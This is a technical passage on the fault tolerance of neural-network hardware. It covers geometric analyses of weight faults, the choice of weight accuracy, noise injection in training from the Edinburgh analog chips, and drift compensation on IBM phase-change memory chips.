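Mark Dzwonczyk, a master's student at MIT, applied the geometric method to hardware faults. Researchers often claimed that neural networks tolerate faults because they spread information over many weights, but he found no measurements of how well this works. He considered three faults. A broken connection sets a weight to zero, and a saturated circuit drives it to its positive or negative limit. The third fault, a reversed sign, is unlikely in a circuit, but he needed it to represent wrong inputs from an earlier layer.

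Dzwonczyk scaled each weight arrow to length 1 and assumed it was equally likely to point in any direction. He derived the angle θ for each fault and averaged θ/π over 100,000 random samples. The table gives the resulting chance of a wrong answer from one neuron.

| Fault | One weight of 10 | One weight of 100 | One weight of 500 | Ten weights of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost | 8.1% | 2.5% | 1.1% | 9.9% |
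| Sign reversed | 16.1% | 5.1% | 2.3% | 19.9% |
| Saturated | 25.8% | 25.1% | 25.1% | 41.1% |

The 2.5% error rate for losing one weight in 100 is lower than the 3.2% above because random weights vary in size, and losing a small one does little harm. For a single lost or reversed weight, the error rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of inputs. If a fixed share of the weights fails, adding inputs barely lowers the error rate. Losing a tenth of the weights gives an error rate of about 10% whether the neuron has 100 inputs or 500.

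A saturated weight is much worse than a lost one, partly because Dzwonczyk let a saturated weight reach 1, the length of the whole weight arrow, which turns the arrow by about 45 degrees. On a crossbar, a device stuck at its maximum produces a weight no larger than the largest in the layer. If the largest weight is five times the typical one, the geometric rule gives an error rate of about 15% for a neuron with 100 inputs. This is still about six times the rate for a lost weight, so a designer who can choose how a device fails should make it fail towards zero.

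Dzwonczyk's calculations for whole networks are less reliable. For a network with layers of 100, 100 and 10 neurons, he assumed that one weight in the first layer was lost and calculated a 21% chance that at least one of the ten outputs would be wrong. The chance cannot exceed 2.5%, because all the other neurons work correctly, so an output can be wrong only when the damaged neuron is wrong, which happens for 2.5% of inputs.

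The mistake comes from using an average share of wrong inputs. The average works when every neuron has weight errors and the layer is wide, because several neurons are then wrong for almost any input. With a single damaged neuron, the second layer is usually entirely correct, but when that neuron is wrong, about five neurons in the second layer are wrong together. Calculating the two cases separately gives a failure rate of about 2%.

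The correction also weakens the thesis's argument for sparse connections, in which each neuron feeds only a few others so that errors have fewer ways to spread. Dzwonczyk calculated a failure rate of 0.1% for a sparse network with an additional layer of 100 neurons, but he counted only one of the ten neurons in the preceding layer through which an error could reach each output. With all ten, the rate is about 0.8%. Sparse connections still reduce the failure rate, but by a factor of two or three, compared with 200 in the thesis. His simulations could not reveal either mistake because they averaged the formula for a single neuron and never ran a network on input patterns.

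### Choosing the accuracy of the weights

A hardware designer usually knows the acceptable output error and has to find the weight accuracy that will achieve it. Stephen Piché, who had worked on Madalines at Stanford, developed a method for this in *The selection of weight accuracies for Madalines* (1995). He treated the weight errors as random variables and derived the variance of the output error for networks with three kinds of neurons. Linear neurons output the weighted sum, threshold neurons output +1 or −1, and sigmoid neurons pass the sum through a smooth S-shaped curve. The formulas agreed closely with his simulations. He found that a threshold network needs more accurate weights than a sigmoid network to achieve the same output variance.

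A single layer is enough to show why. In a linear neuron with random weights and inputs, scaled so that its output has a variance of 1, a 10% weight change adds an error with a variance of 0.1² = 0.01. The same weight change makes a threshold neuron's output wrong 3.2% of the time. Each wrong output is off by 2, which gives a squared error of 4, so the average squared error is 4 × 0.032 = 0.13.

To bring this down to 0.01, the threshold neuron can be wrong only 0.25% of the time, which requires a weight change of about 0.8%. Its weights must therefore be almost 13 times as accurate as the linear neuron's. The gap widens as the requirement gets stricter, because the linear neuron's error variance falls with the square of the weight change, while the threshold neuron's falls only in proportion to it. A sigmoid neuron behaves like the linear one when the weight errors are small, as the variance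 formula for smooth networks predicts, but the errors must be smaller if the sigmoid is steeper.

If weight errors are proportional to the weights, the linear neuron in this example could use any device in the 1 to 10% error range that Joshi and colleagues give, but the threshold neuron would need a device with an error slightly below 1%.

The variance of the output error measures how far the output moves from its trained value, but a designer may care more about how far the output is from the correct answer. *A Quantitative Study of Fault Tolerance, Noise Immunity, and Generalization Ability* (Bernier and colleagues, 2000) linked the two for multilayer perceptrons, feedforward networks that usually have smooth activation functions. Its sensitivity measures are directly related to the rise in mean squared error, the average squared difference between a network's outputs and the correct ones.

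If the trained output differs from the correct one by a, and weight noise adds a random error b, the squared error is (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b². When b averages to zero, so does 2ab, and the expected squared error rises by the average of b², which is the output variance. For the first exclusive-or network, the variances for the four inputs are 0, 8.25σ², 8.25σ² and 122.5σ², which average 34.75σ². At σ = 0.05, weight noise raises the mean squared error from 0 to about 0.087.

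Bernier and colleagues propose using the expected rise to choose between sets of weights that perform equally well without noise. They also propose using it to predict how a given piece of hardware will perform, based on its accuracy, before transferring the weights to it. Training can also reduce the sensitivity directly.

An average over all inputs, such as the 0.087, can hide where the errors occur. In the exclusive-or network, the input (1,1) alone accounts for 88% of the rise in mean squared error.

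### Trained weights and real inputs

In *Robustness of feedforward neural networks*, Piché (1992) assumed random weights and inputs, which make a general formula possible, and found that every layer of a Madaline amplifies errors. He concluded that such networks are "not inherently robust". This is a fair description of a typical network with random weights, but training is meant to produce weights that differ from typical random ones.

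Suppose a neuron has 100 weights, each +1 or −1, with random errors whose standard deviation is 0.1. Together, the errors typically change the sum by about 1. For random inputs, the sum is typically about 10 away from zero but often much closer, and nearly all the wrong answers come from sums close to zero. If training has matched the weights to a pattern so that 70 of the 100 inputs have the same sign as their weights, the sum is 70 − 30 = 40, and weight errors of this size will almost never reverse the answer. If only 51 signs match, the sum is 2, and the answer is wrong about 2.3% of the time. An error rate calculated for random inputs could therefore be far too high for a neuron that mostly receives patterns it recognizes clearly.

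It could also be too low. Training can produce large weights whose contributions nearly cancel, as they do for (1,1) in the exclusive-or network. Real inputs can make such cancellation common. For instance, neighboring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so a neuron that detects small differences between them subtracts large, nearly equal numbers. Its sum is small for most photographs, so weight errors can easily reverse the sum's sign.

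The Edinburgh arrow-reading chip is a useful test of the random-weight formula because its neurons also have hard thresholds. Under the formula, wrong outputs in the first layer should produce a larger share of wrong outputs in the second. But the chip's final answer was usually right even when a first-layer neuron was wrong. The chip is too small and its task too simple to show whether this holds for large networks, but training clearly gave its second layer more margin than random weights would have.

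Dzwonczyk recognized the problem and recommended comparing the weights of trained networks with his random ones. A designer can avoid the assumption for a particular network by running that network on real inputs and recording each neuron's weighted sum. If the weight errors are independent and have a standard deviation σ, the sum of a neuron with n inputs of +1 or −1 has an error with standard deviation σ√n. The same normal distribution as before then gives the chance that the sum changes sign, with the size of the recorded sum as the margin. The designer still has to carry the wrong outputs through the later layers, most simply by simulating many noisy copies of the whole network.

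## Edinburgh's experiments with noise added during training

Sensitivity formulas predict how badly a set of weights will suffer from noise, but they do not produce better weights. In the early 1990s two electrical engineers at the University of Edinburgh, Alan Murray and Peter Edwards, looked for a training method that would. Murray and Edwards, in *Synaptic Weight Noise During MLP Learning Enhances Fault-Tolerance, Generalisation and Learning Trajectory*, reported that networks tolerate damage better if the computer randomly disturbs their weights throughout training. This is noise injection. (MLP stands for multilayer perceptron.)

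### Accurate but imprecise circuits

Murray's group built analog neural chips and knew their faults well. *Generic Analog Neural Computation*, by Churcher, Baxter and colleagues, describes one of them, EPSILON, which held 3,600 weights. Its circuits had a precision of about 7 bits, or 128 distinguishable levels, and circuits that should have matched differed markedly. To train the chip to classify 11 vowel sounds, the group trained a network on a workstation, loaded the weights onto the chip, and then continued training with the chip computing the outputs, so that the weight changes compensated for its errors. The chip classified 115 of 176 new vowel samples correctly, compared with 119 for the best network on the workstation.

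The result was good, but the group would have had to repeat part of the training on every chip. *Analogue imprecision in MLPs implications and learning improvements*, Edwards's doctoral thesis (1994), distinguishes accuracy from precision. A multiplier that returns 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 when the answer is 1.0 is accurate on average but imprecise, while one that always returns 1.2 is precise but inaccurate. Good design can make analog circuits very accurate, but their precision stays limited. Edwards found that precision mattered much less than accuracy for a variety of problems, and that imprecision during training could improve the finished network.

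### Averaging the error over the noise

Murray and Edwards explained the benefit by working out what noise adds to the error that training tries to reduce. Let ε be the difference between the network's output and the correct one, and let the error be ½ε². Their noise is proportional, so each weight wᵢ becomes wᵢ(1 + δᵢ), where the δᵢ are independent, average zero and have variance σ². With gᵢ and Hᵢⱼ again standing for the first and second derivatives of the output, the noise changes the output by a + b, where

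a = Σᵢ gᵢwᵢδᵢ and b = ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ Hᵢⱼwᵢwⱼδᵢδⱼ.

The error becomes ½(ε + a + b)², which multiplies out to ½ε² + εa + ½a² + εb plus smaller terms. Averaged over the noise, εa disappears because a averages to zero. The other two terms remain:

average error ≈ ½ε² + (σ²/2) Σᵢ wᵢ²gᵢ² + (σ²/2) ε Σᵢ wᵢ²Hᵢᵢ.

The middle term is half the output variance under proportional noise. It is never negative, so it acts as a penalty on sensitivity. In the two exclusive-or networks from earlier, Σ wᵢ²gᵢ² for the input (1,1) is 180 in the first network and 22 in the safer one. If δ is equally likely to take any value between −10% and +10%, σ² is 0.0033, and the average error is 0.30 for the first network and 0.037 for the second. Without noise, both have an error of zero, so ordinary training does not favor either one.

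In a neuron without an activation function, gᵢ is the input, so wᵢgᵢ is what weight i contributes to the output. A single weight that contributes 1 adds 1 to the penalty's sum, while ten weights that contribute 0.1 each add only 10 × 0.1² = 0.1 in total. The penalty is therefore lowest when many weights contribute equally, and losing one of the ten then removes a tenth of the output instead of all of it.

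For weights that lead into a hidden neuron, gᵢ also contains the slope of that neuron's activation function. Murray and Edwards used sigmoid neurons, whose output o lies between 0 and 1 and whose slope is o(1 − o). The slope is 0.25 at an output of 0.5 and 0.0475 at an output of 0.95, so the squared slope is about 28 times smaller at 0.95. They predicted that noise would push the outputs of hidden neurons toward 0 or 1. Small changes in the input would then have less effect too, so the network should do better on examples it had not seen.

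This does not contradict Piché's finding that threshold neurons, which are always fully on or off, need more accurate weights than sigmoid neurons. The results differ because the penalty favors sums far from the switching point, and Piché's random weights left many sums close to it.

*Walking Noise* (2022) reported far more extreme on-off behavior when it multiplied the outputs of neurons, not the weights, by random noise. Some layers withstood noise with a standard deviation of up to 10 billion while the network lost no more than 10 percentage points of accuracy on a set of small images. In a simpler network trained on handwritten digits, the noisy outputs split into two groups, one around zero and one far from it. Multiplying zero by noise still gives zero, so a later layer can tell the groups apart.

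The last term in the average error depends on the sign of ε and can be negative. Suppose a sigmoid neuron should output 1 but outputs 0.2, so ε = −0.8. For a weight with an input of 1, the second derivative is 0.096, and ε times this is −0.077. The squared first derivative is only 0.026, so noise lowers the average error at this point. The sigmoid curves upwards there, so random disturbances raise the output more than they lower it, which moves the average output closer to 1. Murray and Edwards argued that this term steers early training towards promising weights even when their present error is higher, and so shortens training. Once the errors are small, the term has little effect. *Modelling weight- and input-noise in MLP learning* (Edwards and Murray, 1996) later found that the term can influence the final weights in realistic problems, but that the first-derivative penalty dominates.

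### Eyes and letters

Murray and Edwards tested the predictions on two tasks. In the first, a network had to decide whether a patch of 16 by 16 gray pixels from a photograph of a face showed an eye. The patches without eyes came from random places elsewhere on the face. In the second, a network received a letter drawn on a grid of 5 by 5 black or white pixels and had to switch on the matching output out of 26. They kept the networks small so that spare neurons would not provide fault tolerance by themselves.

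During training, each δ was equally likely to take any value up to a limit of 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40%. The Edinburgh researchers lowered the limit smoothly to 1% as the network approached convergence. They trained 35 networks for each task and noise level, since the result of a single run depends on its random starting weights.

To measure fault tolerance, they removed up to a quarter of the connections at random and tested the networks on the training examples. Networks trained with noise lost accuracy more slowly on both tasks. On the letter task, they also added Gaussian noise to the pixels, and again the networks trained with weight noise did better. Unseen faces gave the clearest figures:

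| Limit of the training noise | Standard deviation | Unseen patches classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 67.9% |
| 10% | 5.8% | 70.4% |
| 20% | 11.5% | 70.4% |
| 30% | 17.3% | 72.5% |
| 40% | 23.1% | 75.4% |

The share of wrong answers fell from 32.1% to 24.6%, or by almost a quarter. Murray and Edwards give only averages, so it is unclear how much the 35 networks at each noise level differed, but the improvement from 0 to 40% noise is large and the trend is consistent.

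To measure training time, the Edinburgh researchers trained networks on the letter task from 1,000 random starting points at each noise level. Noise of up to 30% shortened training on average. Higher levels made training erratic, although the finished networks continued to improve as noise rose past 40%.

These experiments damaged the networks by deleting weights, so they do not show how the networks would perform with Gaussian weight noise. Deleting a weight is a proportional error of −100%, which does little harm when the weight is small. Spreading a function over many small weights therefore protects against deletions. With additive noise, spreading helps most when the largest weight also shrinks and the noise shrinks with it, as happened with the ten copies of each exclusive-or neuron.

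The derivation is also much less reliable than the measurements because it holds only for small errors. Murray and Edwards acknowledge that it is not quantitatively valid at 40% noise. For example, in the first exclusive-or network, the second hidden neuron has a sum of 0.5 for the input (1,1). Noise of up to 40% gives this sum a standard deviation of 0.48, so the neuron often switches off.

The penalty grows with the square of the noise, so lowering the noise from 40% to 1% during training made the penalty 1,600 times weaker. The networks' tolerance must therefore have come mostly from the region of weights that training had reached earlier, when the noise was strong.

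### Noise on inputs and neurons

Other researchers were adding noise to the training inputs, which was already known to help networks with unseen examples. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise Is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed why. His expansion includes a term with second derivatives, which can become arbitrarily negative and so causes trouble if an algorithm minimizes it directly. For training, he reduced it to a penalty on first derivatives alone, which makes the output a smoother function of the input.

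Training with input noise cannot replace training with weight noise, because an error in an input reaches every neuron the input feeds, and its effects can cancel. Suppose an input feeds two active ReLU neurons through weights of 1, and their output weights are 6 and −6. An error of 0.1 in the input adds 0.6 to the output through one neuron and subtracts 0.6 through the other, so the output does not change. If the input is 1 and its two weights have independent errors of 0.1 each, the output is typically off by √(0.6² + 0.6²) = 0.85. Training with noisy inputs would therefore not discourage such a pair, even though the pair makes the network vulnerable on analog hardware.

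*The Effects of Adding Noise During Backpropagation Training on a Generalization Performance* (An, 1996) compared input noise with weight noise on a classification problem and a regression problem, in which the network has to predict a number. Input noise improved performance on new examples in both problems, but weight noise improved it only in classification.

Other researchers made whole neurons fail during training. In 1990, Carlo Séquin and Reed Clay randomly disabled hidden neurons, and the finished networks withstood such failures better. Judd and Munro, in *Nets with Unreliable Hidden Nodes Learn Error-Correcting Codes*, reversed the sign of randomly chosen hidden neurons, the same fault that spreads from layer to layer in Stanford's threshold networks. Their networks were trained to identify which one of several inputs was on. As Judd and Munro raised the misfire rate during training,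 the patterns of hidden outputs for different inputs grew further apart, until the rate neared 50%. If two patterns differ in five neurons, a pattern with two misfires is still closer to the correct one than to the other. Engineers use the same principle to design error-correcting codes for unreliable communication channels, and here training produced such codes without a special error function.

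Misfires that were not independent required a different network. In one experiment, at most one neuron could misfire in each half of a hidden layer of six. Training produced a code that repeated one bit three times in each half, but the network could decode it only after Judd and Munro inserted two reliable neurons before the output.

In *Effects of Noise on Convergence and Generalization in Recurrent Networks*, Jim, Horne and Giles applied weight noise to recurrent networks, which feed their outputs back into themselves. Their networks read a string of zeros and ones and had to decide whether it contained an even number of each. A recurrent network uses the same weights at every step, so they could keep one draw of the noise for the whole string or redraw it at each step, and they could also let the noise accumulate from step to step. They compared eight variants, with 500 simulations per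 data point. Additive noise at each step worked best, shortening training and improving accuracy on new strings. Training never converged when they drew the noise once per string and let it accumulate at every step.

They attributed the advantage of additive over proportional noise to the factor wᵢ² in the penalty, which discourages the large weights that recurrent networks need to keep their neurons fully on or off over many steps. This explanation, like the Edinburgh one, assumes that training with noise minimizes the average error of the noisy network.

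### What weight-noise training minimizes

*Objective functions of online weight noise injection training algorithms for MLPs* (2011) showed that training with additive noise minimizes the average error of a network with additive noise, but that training with proportional noise usually doesn't minimize the average error of a network with proportional noise. *A Limitation of Gradient Descent Learning* (2020) confirmed the difference in simulations of a simple regression problem and of handwritten digit recognition.

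The mismatch arises because the usual algorithm computes the derivative of the error at the noisy weights but uses it to change the stored weights. For a single weight w with an input of 1 and a correct output of 1, additive noise e makes the output w + e. If e has mean 0 and variance σ², the average squared error is (w − 1)² + σ², which is lowest at w = 1. The algorithm changes w in proportion to −(w + e − 1), which averages to −(w − 1), so training also settles at 1.

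With proportional noise, the output is w(1 + δ), and the average squared error is (w − 1)² + σ²w². This error is lowest at w = 1/(1 + σ²), or 0.95 for noise of up to 40%. But the algorithm changes w in proportion to −(w(1 + δ) − 1), which averages to −(w − 1), so training again settles at w = 1 instead of the weight with the lowest error.

The algorithm leaves out a factor of 1 + δ. Raising w by 0.01 raises the noisy weight by 0.01 × (1 + δ), so the correct derivative contains this factor. Modern automatic differentiation software includes it if the programmer writes the noise as a multiple of the weight. Without it, training still reduces the derivatives gᵢ in the Edinburgh penalty, Σ wᵢ²gᵢ², but treats wᵢ² as a constant and so does not directly shrink the weights. If Jim and colleagues computed their updates in the usual way, without this factor, a pressure towards small weights cannot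 explain why proportional noise did worse.

In a multilayer perceptron, weight noise during training still pushes the network somewhat to spread its work across neurons, because the derivative of the output with respect to a hidden neuron's weight contains the output weight that follows it. The hidden neurons in a radial basis function network respond to inputs near fixed points, and in the simplest version training adjusts only the output weights. The derivatives then depend only on the inputs, so training cannot change them and the noise does not push the network to spread its work. Ho, Leung and Sum (2010), in *Convergence and Objective Functions of Some Fault/Noise-Injection-Based Online Learning Algorithms*, proved that training with weight noise minimizes only the ordinary squared error in such networks, so the noise cannot make them more fault-tolerant.

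Better weights exist for proportional noise. Sum (2007) derived the exact average squared error for these networks in *Towards an objective function based framework for fault tolerant learning*. It is the ordinary squared error plus the noise variance times Σ wᵢ²φᵢ², where φᵢ² is the average squared output of hidden neuron i. The output is linear in the weights, so the formula holds at any noise level and a designer can solve for the best weights directly. In *Online training and its convergence for faulty networks with multiplicative weight noise*, Han, Feng and colleagues proposed a training algorithm to correct the mismatch.

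*Regularization Effect of Random Node Fault/Noise on Gradient Descent Learning Algorithm* (2021) found that training a multilayer perceptron with random failures of whole neurons minimizes the average error of a network with the same failures. Séquin and Clay's method, which used such failures, therefore had a firmer theoretical basis than training with proportional weight noise.

Murray and Edwards had called their results "perfectly general" for all training schemes that adjust weights in small steps, and *Synaptic weight noise during multilayer perceptron training* (Murray and Edwards, 1993) repeated the phrase. That claim was too strong. The radial basis function networks show only that it does not extend to every kind of network, since the Edinburgh analysis concerned multilayer perceptrons. An's regression problem is stronger evidence against the claim, because it used a multilayer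 perceptron and weight noise did not help the network generalize. Neither result overturns the gains measured on eyes and letters. The 2020 analysis does not describe those experiments exactly, because it assumes noise that persists, whereas Murray and Edwards had reduced theirs to 1% by the end of training.

### Penalties without noise, and a test on the chip

If the benefit of weight noise comes from a penalty, training can add that penalty to the error directly and leave out the noise. *Penalty terms for fault tolerance* (Edwards and Murray, 1997) compared two such penalties with weight noise and found that the penalties also produced fault-tolerant networks under a realistic model of hardware errors. *Towards Optimally Distributed Computation* (Edwards and Murray, 1998) developed penalties that spread the computation evenly over the weights, and reported better fault tolerance and generalization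 on one artificial and one real task. An explicit penalty avoids the missing factor and the randomness of noisy training, but it requires calculating how sensitive the output is to each weight. Noise injection needs little more than a random number generator, which helps explain why researchers later chose it for much larger networks, including those on IBM's phase-change memory chips.

Edwards and Murray also returned to EPSILON, whose errors were not limited to deleted weights. In *Fault tolerance via weight noise in analog VLSI implementations of MLPs* (1998), they trained networks with weight noise entirely in software and then ran them on the chip. The method worked, but networks trained with noise needed a larger dynamic range (the span between the smallest and largest values that the circuits can represent), and EPSILON's was too limited to exploit their fault tolerance fully. They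 probably needed this range because neurons that are firmly on or off require large sums, and often large weights. At a fixed η, large weights also bring more noise to the whole layer.

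## IBM's phase-change memory chips

Joshi and colleagues at IBM in Zurich applied noise injection to an image classifier with 361,722 weights, a hundred times as many as Edinburgh's EPSILON chip could hold. When they wrote the weights to phase-change memory (PCM) devices, the network lost almost no accuracy. Keeping that accuracy for a day was harder because the stored weights drift.

### How a phase-change device holds a weight

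A PCM device is a small piece of alloy between two electrodes. The alloy conducts electricity well when its atoms form a crystal and poorly when they are disordered, as in glass. A short, strong pulse of current melts the alloy next to the narrow bottom electrode. The pulse ends abruptly, so the melt solidifies into a glass before it can crystallize. The larger this glassy region, the lower the conductance. A weaker pulse heats the region just enough to crystallize part of it, which raises the conductance again.

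Joshi and colleagues programmed each device with a circuit that read the device's conductance and sent a stronger or weaker pulse depending on the gap to the target. The circuit stopped when the conductance was within 0.25 microsiemens of the target, or after 55 attempts. About 25 seconds later, the typical error was 0.94 microsiemens, which is more than the tolerance, presumably because the conductance keeps fluctuating and drifting after the last check.

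As in many crossbars, each weight has a pair of devices, one for each sign. The target for a weight W is

G = W × G_max/W_max,

where W_max is the largest absolute weight in the layer and G_max is the highest conductance that the circuit can program reliably, here 25 microsiemens. If the largest weight is 0.5, a weight of −0.2 has a target of −10 microsiemens. The circuit programs the negative device to 10 and resets the positive one to nearly zero. The typical error of 0.94 microsiemens gives a relative noise level η of 0.94/25, or 3.8%, which amounts to 0.019 for every weight in this layer.

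### Why one correction factor is not enough

PCM devices drift because the atoms in the glassy region slowly settle into a more stable arrangement. In IBM's devices, ν, the exponent in the drift law, averaged about 0.06. A device that holds 20 microsiemens 25 seconds after programming therefore holds

20 × (86,400/25)^(−0.06) = 12.3 microsiemens

after a day, or 61% of its earlier value.

Suppose a column has two equal inputs and weights stored as +20 and −15 microsiemens. The output is proportional to the sum of the weights, 5 microsiemens. The table shows the output after a day, before and after dividing by the average factor of 0.61.

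| | Positive device | Negative device | Difference | Corrected difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 25 seconds | 20.0 | 15.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| After a day, both with ν = 0.06 | 12.3 | 9.2 | 3.1 | 5.0 |
| After a day, ν = 0.07 and 0.05 | 11.3 | 10.0 | 1.3 | 2.2 |

The drift correction multiplies the output by a factor. To find this factor, a circuit applies a fixed voltage to the rows and compares the total current with the total just after programming. The total doesn't show which devices drifted faster, so a slight difference in drift speed leaves more than half of the output missing even after the correction.

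The relative error that remains in a corrected weight is approximately

−(ν − ν̄) × ln(t/t₀),

where ν̄ is the average exponent and t₀ is 25 seconds. If the exponents have a standard deviation of 0.01, the remaining error is typically 8% of each weight after a day and 14% after a year. Differences in drift thus act like proportional weight noise that grows with the logarithm of time. The assumed spread is realistic. Rasch, Mackin and colleagues (2023), in *Hardware-aware training for large-scale and diverse deep learning inference workloads*, use standard deviations fitted to measured devices, which range from 0.008 for highly conductive devices to 0.045 for the least conductive ones.

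### The training method

Joshi and colleagues credit Murray and Edwards with the idea of weight-noise training. The Edinburgh noise was proportional to each weight, however, while theirs is additive and matches the measured error of the devices. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Start from a network that ordinary training has already made accurate.
2. For each training image, draw a random error for every weight from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation η × W_max.
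3. Add the errors to the weights and compute the network's output (the forward pass).
4. Go back to the clean weights and use them to calculate how each weight should change (the backward pass).
5. After a batch of images, update the clean weights. Clip any weight that lies more than α standard deviations from zero back to that limit.
6. Find the new W_max in each layer and repeat from step 2.

For this classifier, called ResNet32, clipping the weights at two standard deviations (α = 2) worked best. Clipping reduces noise because the largest weight determines the noise for the whole layer. If that weight is five standard deviations from zero, an η of 3.8% produces noise equal to 19% of a standard deviation. Clipping at two standard deviations reduces this to about 8%. Without clipping, one growing weight could keep raising the noise on all the others during training.

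The algorithm needs only one number from the hardware, η, which engineers can measure once for each type of device. The value can be approximate because a broad range of training noise levels gave similar accuracy.

Retraining mostly adjusted the constants in the batch normalization layers and left the weights close to their original values. The benefit therefore probably came more from adapting the normalization to noisy signals than from spreading the computation over many weights, the effect Murray and Edwards had described.

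Other kinds of training noise also worked. Joshi and colleagues tried proportional weight noise and noise on the training images, each layer's inputs and the neurons' sums. With tuning, all four gave similar accuracy just after programming. The success of noisy images is surprising, because input noise doesn't discourage pairs of large weights whose effects cancel. Such pairs may have been rare in this network. But additive weight noise didn't require a search for the right strength, and with it accuracy fell less as the devices drifted.

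### One day on 723,444 devices

The test used CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel color photographs in ten categories. Joshi and colleagues wrote the trained weights to 723,444 devices on a prototype chip without first screening out defective ones. Of the devices meant to have a nonzero conductance, 99.1% reached their target. After 25 seconds, accuracy was 93.75%, compared with 93.87% for the original network in software, a difference of 12 images out of 10,000.

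The devices only stored the weights. A circuit read their conductances one at a time, and software used the readings to do all the multiplication, addition, normalization and drift correction. The experiment therefore included real programming errors, read noise, drift and defective devices, but not the errors that arise when hundreds of devices feed current into one column, such as voltage losses along the wires. In simulations, converting each layer's inputs and outputs to 8 bits reduced accuracy by less than 0.05 percentage points.

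Without drift correction, accuracy fell to 10%, the rate for random guessing, within about 1,000 seconds. By then, an average device had lost only about 20% of its conductance. But if each layer passes on 80% of its signal, only 11% remains after ten layers, while the digitally stored normalization constants stay the same. The network's shortcuts, which carry signals past some layers, did not prevent the drop in accuracy.

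With one correction factor per layer, accuracy stayed above 92.6% for the whole day. Recalibrating batch normalization kept it above 93.5%. Batch normalization subtracts the average of a neuron's sums and divides by their standard deviation, using values recorded during training. Joshi and colleagues recorded new values by passing 2,600 training images through the drifted network, which gave each output channel its own correction.

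Recalibration can restore the average and spread of the column's output over many images, but it cannot repair individual weights. In the two-device example, the ratio of the weights fell from 1.33 to 1.13, and recalibration leaves that ratio unchanged. It also requires representative images and extra computation, which the chip can do when idle. Using a model fitted to the devices, Joshi and colleagues estimated that recalibration's advantage over a single factor would grow from 0.9 percentage points after a day to 1.8 after a year.

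The measurements come from one set of weights on one chip, so they are little evidence of how much copies would differ. But the device model reproduced the measured decline well, so it is a reasonable basis for simulating other copies and networks too large for the chip.

### ImageNet is more sensitive

One such network, ResNet34, has 21.8 million weights and sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. With all layers on simulated PCM devices, it reached 71.6% accuracy, about 6 percentage points better than the same network after ordinary training or training for 4-bit weights. As Joshi and colleagues had expected, tolerance to rounding did not carry over to random errors.

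The networks tolerated much less weight noise on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. When equal noise was added to the weights in training and in use, ResNet32 on CIFAR-10 stayed within half a percentage point of its software accuracy up to an η of 5%. ResNet34 on ImageNet lost more than half a point even at about 1.2% when every layer was noisy. One likely reason is that ImageNet's 1,000 categories leave smaller margins between the best answer and the next.

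ResNet34's accuracy of 71.6% was well above what it achieved with additive noise of 3.8%. Most of its weights are small, and real PCM devices have smaller errors at low conductance, so using a single noise level for all weights overstated the noise on most of them. The first and last layers contain less than 3% of the weights, and keeping them digital raised accuracy to 71.9%. With recalibrated normalization, the network stayed above 71% for a simulated year.

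### Multiplication on the chip

IBM's HERMES chip performs multiplication in the phase-change devices. *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory* (Le Gallo, Khaddam-Aljameh and colleagues, 2022) describes 64 crossbars of 256 by 256 weights, with digital circuits beside them for normalization and activation functions. Each weight has four devices, two for each sign. For a large weight, the circuit makes one of that sign's two devices fully crystalline and adjusts the other to supply the rest. This keeps the programming error down because fully crystalline and fully reset devices vary least.

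A classifier with 1.87 million weights reached 92.81% accuracy on CIFAR-10, 0.86 percentage points below the 93.67% reached in software. This loss is larger than the 0.12 points in the earlier experiment, though the networks differ. A simulation with only weight errors and 8-bit rounding nearly reproduced the chip's accuracy. Rounding accounted for 0.2 to 0.3 points of the loss and weight errors for most of the rest. With only one device per sign, the classifier reached 92.23%.

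Le Gallo and colleagues trained the network with twice the measured programming noise, plus noise on each crossbar's output. They used the IBM Analog Hardware Acceleration Kit, public software that simulates analog hardware during training. The chip performed all the network's computation except one simple operation that shrinks images between layers. An external circuit carried data from one layer to the next.

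A second network, which writes captions for photographs, filled all 64 crossbars. Its average scores were almost the same as in software, although some captions were better and others worse.

HERMES can perform 9.76 trillion operations per second per watt when it handles positive and negative inputs in one step. But Le Gallo and colleagues ran all their accuracy tests in a more precise four-step mode, in which the chip performs 2.48 trillion operations per second per watt.

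### Training with measured errors

Rasch and colleagues made three changes to the way Joshi's team had added weight noise. First, they drew the noise from measured programming errors, whose standard deviation rises from 0.26 microsiemens near zero conductance to about 1.1 near the maximum. Second, they used the same noisy weights in the forward and backward passes. Third, they increased the noise gradually during training. They also simulated the converters, voltage losses in the wires and noise at each crossbar's output.

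A chain of two weights shows what the second change does. Suppose an input of 1 passes through weight u and then weight v, and the correct output is t. If v has a random error e with variance σ², the output is (v + e)u, and the average squared error is

(vu − t)² + σ²u².

The second term favors a smaller u, so that less signal passes through the noisy weight. To calculate the change in u, the backward pass multiplies the output error by the weight that follows u. If it uses the noisy weight v + e, the average result is (vu − t)v + σ²u. The σ²u part pushes u towards smaller values, and it is missing if the backward pass uses the clean weight v instead.

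Joshi and colleagues found no gain from noise in the backward pass, whereas Rasch and colleagues say it is crucial to handle that noise correctly. On the networks from the earlier study, Rasch and colleagues' full method cut the error rate long after programming by more than 10% on average, but this figure reflects all their changes together.

The simulations covered 11 networks, three of which process text. The table gives error rates in percent for six of the other eight. All the analog results include a correction for average drift.

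| Network and task | Software | Not retrained, after 1 hour | Retrained, after 1 hour | Retrained, after 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet32, CIFAR-10 | 5.8 | 11.7 | 7.1 | 8.4 |
| WideResNet16, 100 categories of small photographs | 20.0 | 26.0 | 20.0 | 21.3 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 23.9 | 32.5 | 24.8 | 27.2 |
| DenseNet121, ImageNet | 25.6 | 47.4 | 28.2 | 36.1 |
| LSTM, speech recognition | 14.1 | 16.1 | 14.3 | 14.5 |
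| RNN-T, speech recognition | 11.8 | 28.2 | 12.4 | 13.3 |

Retraining helped every network, but the benefit lasted longer for some than for others. The recurrent speech networks lost little accuracy over a year. DenseNet121, an image classifier with 121 layers, lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy compared with software. After an hour, five of the 11 networks had lost less than 1% of the gap between software accuracy and random guessing, the target set by Rasch and colleagues.

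ResNet50 also met the target when PCM noise was removed from its most sensitive layers, which contain 2% of its weights. DenseNet121 needed more than half of its weights protected, so using extra devices for a few layers would not be enough for it to meet the target.

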